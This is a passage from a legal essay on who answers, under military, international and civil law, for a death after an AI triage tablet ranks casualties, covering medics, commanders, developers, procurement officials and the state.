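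A medic ordered to "treat our own men first, however badly the prisoners are hurt" could hardly claim that he did not recognise the order as unlawful. The First Geneva Convention requires states to teach its rules to medical personnel in particular, and the rule against favouring one's own side is among the most basic. The same instruction is still unlawful when it is built into software, but it is harder to recognise. If a sergeant tells the medic that the tablet "looks after our boys first", the medic can no longer claim to have thought that the ranking was purely medical.

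The officer who chose the setting might say he thought the law allowed armies to favour their own wounded. Such a mistake about the law is generally no defence under the Rome Statute, and it would be an especially poor excuse from someone in charge of a medical system.

### The captured soldier

In Version 5 of the worked case, the soldier was a captured enemy, and someone had set the tool to favour the medic's own unit. An investigator should start by running the software again with the setting off, because the tool might have ranked the soldier sixth for purely medical reasons, as in Version 1. If he still ranks sixth, the setting was unlawful but did not delay his treatment or cause his death. If he moves up to second, the prosecutor can show that the setting delayed his treatment, but must still prove, as in a homicide case, that earlier treatment would have saved him.

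If the medic did not know about the setting and saw nothing wrong with the prisoner, he has committed no war crime. If he did know about the setting, he breached Article 12 by following the ranking without checking the prisoner himself, but he still lacked the mental state for wilful killing if he had no idea that the prisoner was dying.

His position is much worse if he knew about the setting, saw that the prisoner was pale and confused, and treated comrades with minor wounds first. He could be guilty of wilful killing if he was virtually certain that the prisoner would die and the delay is proved to have caused the death. If he only suspected that the prisoner would die, the ICC would probably acquit him of that charge, but a British court could still convict him under Article 11(4) without proof that the delay caused the death. A court-martial could also try an American medic for dereliction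 or homicide.

The person who chose the setting is the more natural defendant. He had time to think, was not under fire, and decided in advance that wounded enemies would wait. If he knew how many wounded prisoners the tool would rank and what the delay would do to them, the case against him could be stronger than the case against any medic. If he tried the setting once in an exercise and forgot to turn it off, he was negligent but did not commit a war crime, though he would still be subject to military discipline.

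In Version 1, the medic followed a medical ranking and nothing he could see contradicted it. He is not guilty of a war crime, whichever side the soldier was on.

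## When does a commander answer for triage by machine?

A commander can be responsible for a death after triage even if he never saw the patient or used the triage tool. He may have given a bad order, chosen a bad setting for the tool, or issued it without finding out what it misses. Or he may have let his subordinates commit crimes. Lawyers call only this last failing command responsibility, and it is the hardest of the four to apply to a machine's mistake.

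### Orders and settings

A commander who orders a crime is guilty of it, even if the person who carries it out is innocent. Under Article 77 of the UCMJ, anyone who causes an act that would be an offence if he did it himself counts as an offender. The Manual for Courts-Martial adds that he may cause the act through an inanimate instrument. Suppose an American colonel sets his brigade's tablets to rank prisoners last because he wants them to die, and a prisoner dies as a result. The colonel is guilty of murder, even though the medic who followed the ranking suspected nothing.

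An officer who orders medics to follow the algorithm's ranking normally wants them to save more lives. If the order was careless, he can face the same charges as a careless medic, from dereliction of duty to manslaughter, and a homicide charge likewise requires proof that his carelessness caused the death. But he has fewer excuses, because he probably gave the order days or months before the medic followed it, when he had time to read the test results and was not under fire.

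### Neglect

The simple negligence standard in *Lawson* applies to a colonel as much as to a lieutenant. If a regulation requires him to train medics on new equipment before they use it, and he hands out the tablets without training them, he may be derelict in his duty. This does not depend on a medic having done anything wrong, and the basic offence does not require a death.

A commander can also make checking impossible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that uses AI to speed up its attacks cannot then cite lack of time as an excuse for not verifying targets. The same argument applies to triage. If a commander halves the number of medics because a tablet sorts casualties quickly, he should not be able to say later that the medics were too busy to examine them.

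Neglect of this kind is usually a matter for military discipline. The Yugoslavia tribunal, or ICTY (2001), said in its appeal judgment on the Čelebići prison camp that a commander who fails to keep himself informed, or to set up a system for monitoring his subordinates, may have neglected his duty but is not necessarily criminally liable for what they do.

### Crimes by subordinates

The leading early case on command responsibility is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944. His troops killed thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. An American military commission convicted him without finding that he had ordered the killings, and the Army hanged him in February 1946. The commission held that a commander could be criminally liable when atrocities were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and control them,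 though it said it would be absurd to call him a murderer because one of his soldiers committed a murder.

Yamashita's lawyers said the American offensive had cut him off from his troops. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in the Supreme Court, thought it unfair to wreck an army's communications and then punish its general for losing control. The ICTY later read the case more narrowly, reasoning that the atrocities had gone on for almost eleven months, so Yamashita had enough warning to investigate.

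Additional Protocol I put the doctrine of command responsibility into a treaty in 1977. Article 87 requires commanders to act when they are aware that people under their control have committed or are about to commit a breach. Under Article 86, a superior can be responsible for failing to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress a subordinate's breach if he knew of it or had information that should have enabled him to conclude that it was happening or about to happen.

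Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* applies a similar rule at the ICC. For a military commander, a prosecutor must prove four things:

1. Forces under his effective control committed a crime that the court can try.
2. He knew about it or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known.
3. He did not take the necessary and reasonable steps open to him to prevent, stop or punish the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.
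4. The crime resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

**Control** means the actual ability to prevent or punish crimes, with or without a formal title. The ICTY rejected the argument of Zdravko Mucić, who ran the Čelebići camp, that informal authority was not enough. But it also rejected the prosecutors' theory that substantial influence over the guards could make someone their superior, and it upheld the acquittal of Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated local forces but not controlled the camp.

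**Knowledge** can be quite general. The ICTY gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. It is enough that the information was available to him, even if he never read it. This test is stricter than the one English law applied to the optometrist Honey Rose, who was judged only on what she actually knew.

The ICTY refused to impose a general duty to look for such information. The Rome Statute's "should have known" test appears to be stricter. In 2009, pre-trial judges in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case took it to require commanders to keep themselves informed about their troops. A commander can therefore be guilty because he failed to notice what he should have noticed, a much less serious mental state than the intent to kill required of the soldier who committed the crime.

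**Necessary and reasonable measures** were the main issue in Bemba's appeal. His militia had fought in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003 while he was mostly in Congo. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 over murder, rape and pillaging by his troops. When the ICC (2018) heard his appeal, three of the five judges voted to acquit him, and they set out several principles that would help a commander accused over a triage tool:

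- He need only take measures that he has the power to take.
- He may weigh their costs and choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to work.
- Judges must not use hindsight. They must identify specific measures that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken at the time.
- He is not at fault merely because an inquiry he set up did its job badly. The defects must have been serious, he must have known of them, and he must have had both the means and the authority to correct them.

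The last principle is especially relevant to software. A commander who asks medical experts to investigate a tablet can usually leave the investigation to them. But if he learns that they tested it on only three patients, and he has the authority to order more tests, he should.

Critics thought the judgment too generous. In ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, a contributor from the University of Georgia wrote that it appeared to lighten the commander's burden. Sadat (2019), in *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, described "considerable confusion" over the court's law after the judges issued four separate opinions. The criticism is partly right, since a distant commander can too easily present a weak inquiry as a reasonable measure. But the ban on hindsight seems right for triage, where a death can make a sensible decision look foolish. The judgment also does not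 excuse a commander for being under pressure alone. The Rwanda tribunal held in 2011 that a crisis does not relieve a superior of his duty, as quoted by Case Matrix Network.

**Causation** is the least settled element. Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* list it as a separate element, but a commander's failure to punish a crime cannot have caused that same crime. In 2009, the pre-trial judges in Bemba's case therefore applied the requirement only to the duty to prevent crimes. They thought it enough that the commander's failure had increased the risk of those crimes, which is much easier to prove than the causation English law requires for manslaughter.

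### Captain Medina and American law

The UCMJ contains no separate offence of command responsibility, so an American prosecutor has to use its ordinary offences. Under the Manual's explanation of Article 77, an officer who had a duty to stop a crime can be a party to it only if he failed to intervene in order to help or encourage the offender. Otherwise the prosecutor must prove an offence such as manslaughter or dereliction of duty against the officer himself.

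The test case was Captain Ernest Medina, William Calley's company commander at My Lai. Under the Army's 1956 field manual, a commander was responsible if he knew or should have known, through reports or other means, that his troops were committing war crimes. By the end of Medina's court-martial in 1971, the main charge was the involuntary manslaughter of at least 100 villagers. But the military judge told the court members that they could convict him of it only if he had actually known about the killings and wrongfully failed to stop them. Medina said he had found out too late, and the members acquitted him after about an hour.

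An American military commission sentenced Yamashita to hang on a looser test than this. Congress has since written a "should have known" standard into the Military Commissions Act, but that law applies to foreign enemy fighters, not American officers.

An Army regulation does apply the broader test to the Army's own commanders, making them responsible for war crimes that they should have known about and did nothing to prevent, stop or punish. A commander who breaches it may be guilty of dereliction, but the maximum for basic negligent dereliction is three months' confinement. A British commander could face a war crimes charge on similar facts, because Britain has written the rule in Article 28 into its own law.

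### The missing crime

Every version of command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A medic who treats a prisoner sixth because he trusts a biased ranking has probably not committed one. He did not know that the prisoner had been ranked low for a non-medical reason, and he may not have known that the man was dying. If the medic committed no war crime, his commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

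A triage tablet cannot replace the medic as the commander's subordinate, because software has no intent and nobody can punish it. The Čelebići trial judges held that there can be no superior without a subordinate, and by subordinate they meant a person.

Meloni (2007) explains an old debate over whether command responsibility makes a superior guilty of his subordinates' crimes or of a separate offence of neglect. The second view does not help much in practice to convict a commander who failed to supervise a tool, even though that failure is also neglect. Canada treats a commander's failure as an offence of its own and requires him to have known of the crime or been criminally negligent in not knowing. But the prosecutor must still show that someone under the commander's control committed a war crime.

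The problem disappears when another person had a guilty mind. A medic might discover that the tablet puts prisoners last and welcome the excuse to neglect them, or a staff officer might have chosen that setting. Either can be the subordinate whose crime the commander should have stopped, and the software is the means used to commit it.

### Digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander traditionally has to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations, and discipline offenders. Under the proposal, training an AI system would mean designing, testing and updating it properly, and intervening would mean monitoring it and stopping it when necessary. Software cannot be disciplined, so investigators would use the system's records to find the people at fault.

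The standard would be what the commander should have known. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the parts of the system they control. They reject strict liability, which would convict people without fault, because serious international crimes have always required a guilty mind. They also think their approach needs no new treaty, an advantage when states are reluctant to agree to new rules of war.

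The proposal is sensible as advice to commanders. A commander should not give a medic's work to a new recruit without testing him, watching him and correcting his mistakes, and should be at least as wary of a tablet. The proposal would also discourage commanders from staying ignorant of a tool's faults.

The proposal to treat AI as a commander's subordinate has serious difficulties as criminal law. Scharf and Bazzy write that AI lacks agency and intent. Calling it a subordinate does not change that, so there is still no crime for the commander to prevent. A court could drop the requirement of a crime, but it would then be punishing a commander for a war crime that nobody had committed, because he was careless about software. That would come close to strict liability, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

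Control is another difficulty. A programmer who finished his work two years ago cannot order a medic to do anything and may be unable to switch the tablet off. He has influence over what happens, but the ICTY held in Delalić's case that influence is insufficient. Scharf and Bazzy also accept that opaque systems make it hard to say what a commander should have known. A court that convicted him anyway would be using hindsight, contrary to the Bemba judgment.

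West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, thinks existing law is good enough. She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood how the system worked, whether he authorised it for its intended and lawful use, and whether he met his duties when something went wrong. She would hold him liable if the answer to any of these is no "and a war crime ensues". If a fault was unforeseeable, nobody is criminally responsible, just as nobody is when a part breaks without warning.

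West is right about unforeseeable faults, but her condition that "a war crime ensues" may not be met even when a commander fails all three of her tests and a prisoner dies as a result. A war crime requires intent or knowledge, and nobody involved may have had either. The commander would still be guilty of neglect and perhaps of manslaughter. A legislature that considers those charges too lenient could create an offence of recklessly or negligently fielding a dangerous military system. This would punish the commander for his own conduct without treating a tablet as a soldier.

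### What policy asks of commanders

Armed forces have begun to write down what they expect of people who use AI. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, compared the main policies in 2026. The British Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, requires "appropriate human oversight" and requires defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. Investigators can then ask a named officer why a tool was approved, but the appointment does not make that officer the medics' superior.

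The Pentagon's best-known rule, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, requires people who authorise or operate weapons with autonomous functions to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. It does not cover triage tools, because they are not weapons. The department's broader ethical principles for AI, issued in 2020, do apply to medical software, and they make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgement and care. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to speed up the department's adoption of AI. A commander could cite that strategy as pressure from above, but dereliction remains an offence.

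The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is broader. It asks endorsing states, of which West counted 54 by September 2024, to ensure that their personnel take "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI. It also asks them to make systems auditable by their own defence staff, and to train users and approving officials to understand a system's limits and reduce automation bias.

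The declaration is not binding, and "appropriate care" is not a term from the law of war. West takes it to mean a conscious decision about a particular system in particular circumstances, based on how the system works, the training people have had, and what the law requires. By that standard, a commander who approves a triage tablet for "all operations" without asking whether its cameras work in the dark has not taken appropriate care.

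These policies do not specify how many medics a commander should train or how often to check the software. The Cove similarly criticises Australia's policy of March 2026 for setting out principles but no operational standard for a commander with seconds to decide. Courts will probably treat such policies as evidence of what a careful commander does. A breach becomes a stronger basis for prosecution once an army turns the policy into a regulation with specific duties.

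### Which warnings count?

Different kinds of responsibility require a commander to have had different warnings. Ignoring a report that a triage tablet often misses internal bleeding may be neglect, but the report doesn't give him reason to suspect a war crime. For command responsibility, he must have some reason to suspect that subordinates are deliberately leaving people without care, such as a complaint that prisoners are always treated last however badly they are hurt.

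The validation report supplied with the tool should give a commander his first warning. It might show that developers tested the tool on civilian car-crash victims in warm hospitals, or on actors in an exercise. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be a poor test of a system meant for another. The commander does not have to understand the statistics, but he should ask on whom the developers tested the tool, which injuries it misses, and whether the coming operation differs from the test conditions. He should also treat a lack of answers as a warning.

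The evidence also goes out of date when developers change the software. The Cove article proposes that Australia consider a new legal review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model in a military decision-support system. For triage, a commander should at least ask whether a new version has passed the old tests.

Incident reports are harder to interpret, because every tool makes some mistakes. Suppose that tests found a tool ranking 20% of casualties with hidden abdominal bleeding too low. A brigade has four battalions, and each of them treats five such casualties. In every battalion, the tool ranks two of the five too low. If the true error rate is still 20% and the errors are independent, the chance that any one battalion would see two or more is:

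1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 26%

No battalion commander has much reason for alarm, but the brigade has had eight errors in 20 cases, twice the four expected from the tests. If the error rate in the tests still held, the chance of eight or more would be only about 3%. The brigade commander therefore has good reason to investigate, provided that somebody adds up the battalions' reports and sends him the total. The Cove article suggests something like this for air strikes, with each unit recording which model it used and how it checked the recommendation, and a higher headquarters reviewing the records together.

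Medics' complaints can be the best warning a commander gets, because medics see the patients. A specific complaint, such as "The tablet put three men with belly wounds in the lowest group this week", is much more useful than "I don't trust the tablet", which gives a commander little to act on. One complaint that specific may be enough to require an inquiry. A commander who punishes medics for complaining will hear fewer complaints, and he should not then be able to say that nobody warned him.

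After *Bemba*, a commander who has been warned about the tool's errors can choose a less disruptive measure than withdrawing it, if he reasonably expects that measure to work. For example, he might order medics to question everyone who was near an explosion before accepting a low ranking. If the same errors continue for a month, he can no longer reasonably expect that order to be enough.

### The commander and the surgeon

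The person who understands the tool may not be the person who can stop its use. In many armies, a senior medical officer advises the line commander on medical matters and supervises the medics' clinical work, while the commander decides what they do and where they go. The division varies between armies and units, but it often looks roughly like this:

| Decision | Line commander | Senior medical officer |
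|---|---|---|
| How many medics and helicopters to provide | Decides | Advises |
| Whether to issue the tool | Decides, or carries out a decision from above | Advises on what it misses |
| When medics may override it | Issues the order | Drafts the clinical rule |
| How medics learn to check it | Provides time for training | Sets and supervises the training |
| Whether its errors are acceptable | Acts on the findings | Reviews cases and reports |
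| Which casualty to treat first | Must not interfere for non-medical reasons | Sets medical priorities |

A commander can normally rely on his surgeon's judgement about medicine. If he asks whether a triage tool is safe for casualties with internal bleeding, and the surgeon says yes without having read the test results, the surgeon, not the commander, has neglected his duty. If the surgeon warns in writing that the tool is unsafe and the commander issues it anyway, the commander has little excuse. The surgeon should then tell his medical superiors, if he has any, and train the medics to catch the errors he knows about.

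A surgeon who only advises is probably not a superior for the purposes of command responsibility. In the judgments that Case Matrix Network collects, courts look at whether a person could give orders, whether people followed them, and whether he could enforce discipline. Expertise and a persuasive manner are not enough. A surgeon who commands a medical company has these powers and is in the same legal position as any other commander.

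A brigade surgeon is an intermediate case if he cannot punish medics but can stop them from treating patients, and they follow his clinical orders without question. The Čelebići judgment quotes an earlier ruling that the ability to report offenders to the proper authorities can count as control. If a court decided that the surgeon was a superior but was not acting as a military commander, a different part of Article 28 would apply. CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* explains that he must then have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A surgeon who merely should have known would not be guilty, although a military commander with the same information could be convicted.

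### The commanders in the worked case

In Version 3, the commander had given medics a standing order to follow the ranking, and the soldier died waiting for treatment. Command responsibility applies only if someone committed a war crime, and a medic who obeyed in good faith did not. The commander's own responsibility depends on whether giving the order was careless.

A commander who ordered medics to follow the tool probably did nothing wrong if tests had shown that casualties generally did better that way and the order let medics override the tool when a patient was plainly deteriorating. An absolute order is much harder to justify, especially if he knew that the tool missed internal bleeding, because he could have added an exception in one sentence.

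Even then, his order may not have caused the death. If the soldier looked well throughout, a medic who was free to override the ranking would probably have followed it anyway. The commander's carelessness would then matter for a charge of dereliction but not for homicide. If the soldier was pale and confused, and the medic says he would have treated him earlier without the order, the prosecutor has a better case but must still prove that earlier treatment would have saved the soldier. Without that proof, the commander is more likely to be removed from command than imprisoned.

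In Version 5, the dead man was a captured enemy, and someone had set the tool to favour the medic's own unit. If the commander chose the setting himself, he answers for his own act, and prosecutors do not need to rely on command responsibility. If one of his staff officers chose it, command responsibility may apply in the ordinary way, with the officer as the subordinate. The officer's crime might be wilful killing through medics who suspected nothing, but a prosecutor would first have to prove that he had the state of mind that crime requires.

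If the officer's crime is proved, the commander's defence would depend on what he knew. A medic's complaint that prisoners always came last would put him on notice, and so would a log in which the tablet had ranked dozens of badly wounded prisoners below soldiers with minor cuts. He would find it hard to argue that acting was too burdensome, because turning off the setting might take a minute and would not disrupt any operation.

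If a distant headquarters chose the setting instead, the people responsible are not the field commander's subordinates and he cannot punish them. But he can tell his medics to ignore the ranking for prisoners and report the problem. If he knows that prisoners are dying because of the setting and does nothing, he may be guilty through his own failure to protect people in his custody. If the tool learned the bias from old records without anyone choosing it, he has no subordinate's crime to answer for, but he may still be derelict if he ignored signs of the bias.

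A commander who discovers the setting only after the prisoner's death must not only switch it off to protect other prisoners, but also preserve the logs and either investigate the officer who chose it or report him to someone who can.

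## Can developers, procurement officials or the state be held responsible?

The engineers who built the tablet in the worked case, and the officials who bought it, had months to find out what it missed, while the medic had minutes. The medic is still easier to hold legally responsible, because he is subject to military discipline and was there when the soldier died. Most engineers and many procurement officials are civilians who never saw the patient.

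### When a developer commits a crime

An engineer is not guilty of a crime merely because his software made a fatal mistake. Suppose, however, that tests show the tool putting one in five casualties with abdominal bleeding in the lowest priority group, and the company's product manager tells the army that it has no known faults. If a soldier dies as a result, the manager could be guilty of manslaughter. An English prosecutor would have to prove that he owed the soldier a duty of care and that, given what he knew, the risk of death was serious and obvious. After *Rose*, a test report that he never opened would probably not be enough to prove that he had the necessary knowledge.

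The prosecutor would also have to prove that this fault produced this ranking, that the medic would have treated the soldier sooner given a correct ranking, and that sooner treatment would have saved him. Running corrected software on the recorded readings might settle the first point, and the medic can testify about the second. Most homicide charges after triage fail on the third. Even a prosecutor who was 95% sure of each point, and could treat them as independent, would be only about 86% sure of all three.

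A medic's carelessness would not automatically clear a manager at the company that made the triage tool, since a death can have more than one legal cause. In English law, someone else's free, deliberate and informed decision usually breaks the chain of causation. A medic's decision to trust a ranking is not informed if the company hid a fault in the tool. A company that discloses its tool's faults passes on much of the responsibility for them, because an official who reads the test results and issues the tool anyway has made an informed decision.

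Britain can also prosecute a company for corporate manslaughter if its senior managers' failings were a substantial part of a gross breach of duty. But the fatal injury must generally occur in Britain or on a British ship or aircraft, which excludes most battlefields. The Ministry of Defence is also exempt from the offence for combat operations and hazardous training.

Prosecutors have had more success with offences that do not require proof of a death. In the early 2000s the device maker Synthes promoted a bone cement for spinal operations that its clearance did not cover, and three patients died on the operating table. Four executives went to prison in 2011 for five to nine months. Their offence concerned the unlawful marketing of a medical device, and a responsible executive can commit it without knowing of the violation. A company that sold a triage tool for uses its regulator had never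 reviewed could face a similar charge.

### Suing the company in America

A bereaved family may try to sue the manufacturer instead. The main obstacle is the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court created in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Court held that a supplier has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about.

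The defence therefore depends on who made the design choice that caused the death. It probably protects the company if the army specified that the tool must rank casualties by visible bleeding and the company warned that this would miss abdominal wounds. It probably fails if the army asked only for 80% accuracy and left the method to the company. It generally fails for stock commercial apps too, because an army that buys one has usually specified nothing about its design.

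In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court denied contractors the wider protection from lawsuits they had hoped for in war zones. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army blamed the contractor Fluor for leaving the man unsupervised and letting him borrow tools he did not need. A lower court dismissed Hencely's lawsuit against Fluor because it arose from combat operations. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of.

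Justice Alito, dissenting, feared that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military for giving the bomber access to the base, and that a jury would end up judging wartime decisions. A company that makes triage software could similarly argue that the medic should have examined the patient. This is a drawback of allowing such lawsuits. But Hencely could not sue the government, so if the contractor had also been immune, he would have had nobody to sue.

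In version 5, the army itself may have ordered the setting that favoured its own unit, so the company could argue that it built what the customer wanted. However, the majority in *Hencely* recalled an 1804 case in which a Navy captain had to pay damages for seizing a Danish ship, even though he was following orders, because the orders exceeded the president's legal authority. An order to build a setting that the Geneva Conventions forbid may likewise not protect the company from liability.

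### European product and AI law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its new law on defective products, is more favourable to claimants. It expressly covers software, and its list of exclusions does not include military products. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so a tablet sold before then comes under the 1985 rules, under which it was unclear whether software counted as a product.

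Under the new rules, a claimant must prove that the tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, and the company must then rebut that presumption. Courts can also order the company to disclose evidence. A third party's mistake, such as the medic's, does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

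The directive has no obvious equivalent of the *Boyle* defence. A company escapes liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but an army's contract specification probably does not count as a legal requirement. The biggest gap is software that an army writes for itself, because the directive covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity.

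The EU's AI Act is a separate law about how companies must build and test AI systems. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains. The exclusion also applies when an army adopts a civilian system, according to a recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. Even civilian medical devices do not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI until 2 August 2028, because a law of July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reports. A company may therefore have to pay damages for a defective military triage tool even though the AI Act did not require it to test the tool.

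### What clearance certifies

An official who buys a triage tool will want to know whether a regulator has reviewed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one such tool, APPRAISE-HRI, on 5 April 2024. The US Army developed this Android app, which estimates a casualty's risk of haemorrhage. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, reproduces the FDA's letter and the Army's summary of the evidence.

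The app receives a casualty's heart rate and blood pressure from a portable monitor and assigns a low, average or high risk level every minute. The Army tested it on existing records of 5,895 adult trauma patients from eight transport sites and one emergency department. Patients with haemorrhage were 6.88 times as likely as the others to receive a high level first, and 0.18 times as likely to receive a low one. Multiplying the odds of haemorrhage before the reading by the relevant ratio gives the odds after it. If 10% of casualties are haemorrhaging, the odds are 1 to 9, and a low first reading reduces them to 0.18 to 9, a probability of about 2%.

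| App's risk level | Likelihood ratio | Chance of haemorrhage if 10% of casualties have it | If 30% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 2% | 7% |
| Average | 0.70 | 7% | 23% |
| High | 6.88 | 43% | 75% |

These results are useful, but after a bad explosion, about one in 14 casualties with a low reading might still be bleeding. The app uses only signs that can look normal early in hidden bleeding, so the soldier in Version 1 could easily have received a low score.

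The FDA cleared the app through a less demanding route than full approval, as "substantially equivalent" to existing software that warns of unstable circulation. The review covered the app's stated purpose of helping military medics identify casualties at risk of haemorrhage. The clearance document states that the app is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment". Clearance does not establish that more soldiers survive when medics use the app, that medics should treat casualties in order of their scores, or that any unit carries the app.

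FDA clearance is good evidence that an official acted carefully, as long as he keeps to the purpose the FDA reviewed. A procedure requiring medics to treat casualties strictly by risk level goes beyond that purpose, and an officer who writes one without reading the test results might be derelict in his duty. A civilian American official is normally outside the UCMJ, and federal law generally substitutes the United States for him as the defendant in a negligence lawsuit, so the usual penalty is damage to his career.

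Officials who knowingly distribute something dangerous can face harsher punishment. Michel Garretta, the head of France's national blood transfusion centre, was sentenced to four years in prison in 1992 after the centre distributed clotting products that he knew were contaminated with HIV. The court convicted him of deception about the quality of a product rather than homicide. As in the Synthes case, prosecutors had found an offence that avoided the hardest questions about causation.

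Clearance of this kind also gives a manufacturer little protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that clearance does not generally block state-law claims over a device's design. Full approval blocks many of them. But the applicant for APPRAISE-HRI was the Army's surgeon general, and a soldier harmed by a fault in the Army's design would have to sue the United States, which soldiers usually cannot do. The U.S. Army's *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties* notes that clearance allows the Army to license the app. A company that then built the app to the Army's design would have a strong *Boyle* defence.

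### The state's own responsibility

A state can breach the Geneva Conventions without anyone committing a crime, so a claim against it depends on whether the conduct was the state's and whether it broke an obligation. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state at war is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation. In Version 5, as soon as the setting made a prisoner wait, the state broke the rule that only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment. This is a breach even if no one can find out who chose the setting.

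The state cannot pass this duty to its supplier. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that the state may deploy only systems that comply with that law, but companies have no obligation to make their products comply. They criticise Britain's Ministry of Defence for devoting almost 50 paragraphs of its AI directive to ethics and three to law, and want the ministry to tell companies early what the law requires. For a triage tool, this guidance could include a simple test of whether the tool gives prisoners the same priority as the army's own soldiers with the same wounds.

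State responsibility is hard to enforce because the claimant is normally another state, which needs a court or commission with jurisdiction. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice in 1999 over its conduct in the Congo's civil war. In 2022 the court awarded $325 million, of which $225 million was for harm to people. A captured soldier's government could in theory bring such a claim. In the other versions of the worked case, the soldier belonged to the army that failed him, so the state that would normally claim on his behalf is the one responsible.

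### Why American families can rarely sue

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court barred claims for injuries "incident to military service". Two of the claims it rejected concerned Army surgeons, one of whom had allegedly left a towel in a soldier's abdomen.

Judges have criticised the *Feres* doctrine ever since, but the U.S. Supreme Court left it in place in 2025 when it declined to hear *Beck v. United States*. Cameron Beck, an off-duty Air Force sergeant, was riding his motorcycle home for lunch when a government employee distracted by her phone turned a van in front of him. The lower courts rejected his widow's lawsuit. Justice Sotomayor called *Feres* difficult to justify but thought Congress should change it. Justice Thomas, who has long wanted to overrule it, argued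 that the widow should have won even under the existing rule.

Overruling *Feres* would probably not help the family in the worked case. The 1946 Act separately excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime, which probably include sorting casualties during a battle. It also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

In 2019, Congress created a limited alternative that lets service members or their representatives ask the military to compensate them for malpractice. The eCFR's *Medical Malpractice Claims by Members of the Uniformed Services* (2021), the official online text of the rules, restricts claims to care in hospitals and similar permanent facilities, and excludes care "in the field, battalion aid stations, ships, planes, deployed settings". It also rules out claims over combatant activities, defective products and policy decisions about patient triage. A claim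 over a battlefield death that followed a tablet's triage ranking could fail on all of these grounds.

Most prosecutions fail on causation, but the scheme allows compensation for the loss of a chance of a better outcome. If delayed treatment in a military hospital in Texas had cut a soldier's chance of survival from 70% to 45%, his representative could claim for that loss.

Even eligible patients seldom succeed. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The military has approved less than 10% of medical malpractice claims* that by May 2026 the services had received 764 claims, approved 73 and paid about $15 million of the $400 million that Congress had set aside. Excluding the 293 claims still under review, the approval rate was about 15%. The Department of War's report to Congress, *Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026), gives the same rate for fiscal 2024, when the department settled 12 of 80 claims. It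 rejected 27 mainly for incomplete paperwork, such as a missing expert report, and 25 because it found no substandard care or no causal link. Claimants cannot take a final decision to court.

A bill introduced in December 2025, the HERO Act, would let service members sue over negligent care. But according to congress.wiki, a site that summarises legislation, it too covers only permanent military medical facilities.

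Bereaved families receive money without having to prove fault, including a $100,000 death gratuity and usually life insurance. This is an advantage over a lawsuit that might take years. But the payments are the same whether the soldier died because of a faulty tablet, a careless medic or an untreatable wound, so nobody has to determine the cause.

### Combat immunity in Britain

British service personnel have been able to sue the Ministry of Defence since 1987, but not over everything that happens in battle. In *Mulcahy* (1996), a soldier said his sergeant had damaged his hearing by negligently firing a howitzer during the Gulf War. The Court of Appeal held that soldiers owe each other no duty of care in battle. This rule, known as combat immunity, would probably defeat a claim over a medic's choices under fire.

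The Supreme Court limited combat immunity in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013). Families of soldiers killed in Iraq had sued over poorly protected Land Rovers and over tanks without equipment to prevent friendly fire. By four votes to three, the court let negligence claims over equipment and training proceed, because the immunity does not normally cover decisions made far from the fighting. It warned judges not to impose unrealistic duties on the military, and it left fault to be decided at trial. Since 2021, claims over overseas operations have had a strict six-year limit.

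This distinction is sensible for a triage tool. A medic under fire should not have to worry about being sued, but an official had time to ask whether the tablet detects internal bleeding. In Britain, the family in Version 1 would therefore have a better claim over the purchase or the training than over the medic's actions.

### Does blocking lawsuits put more weight on individuals?

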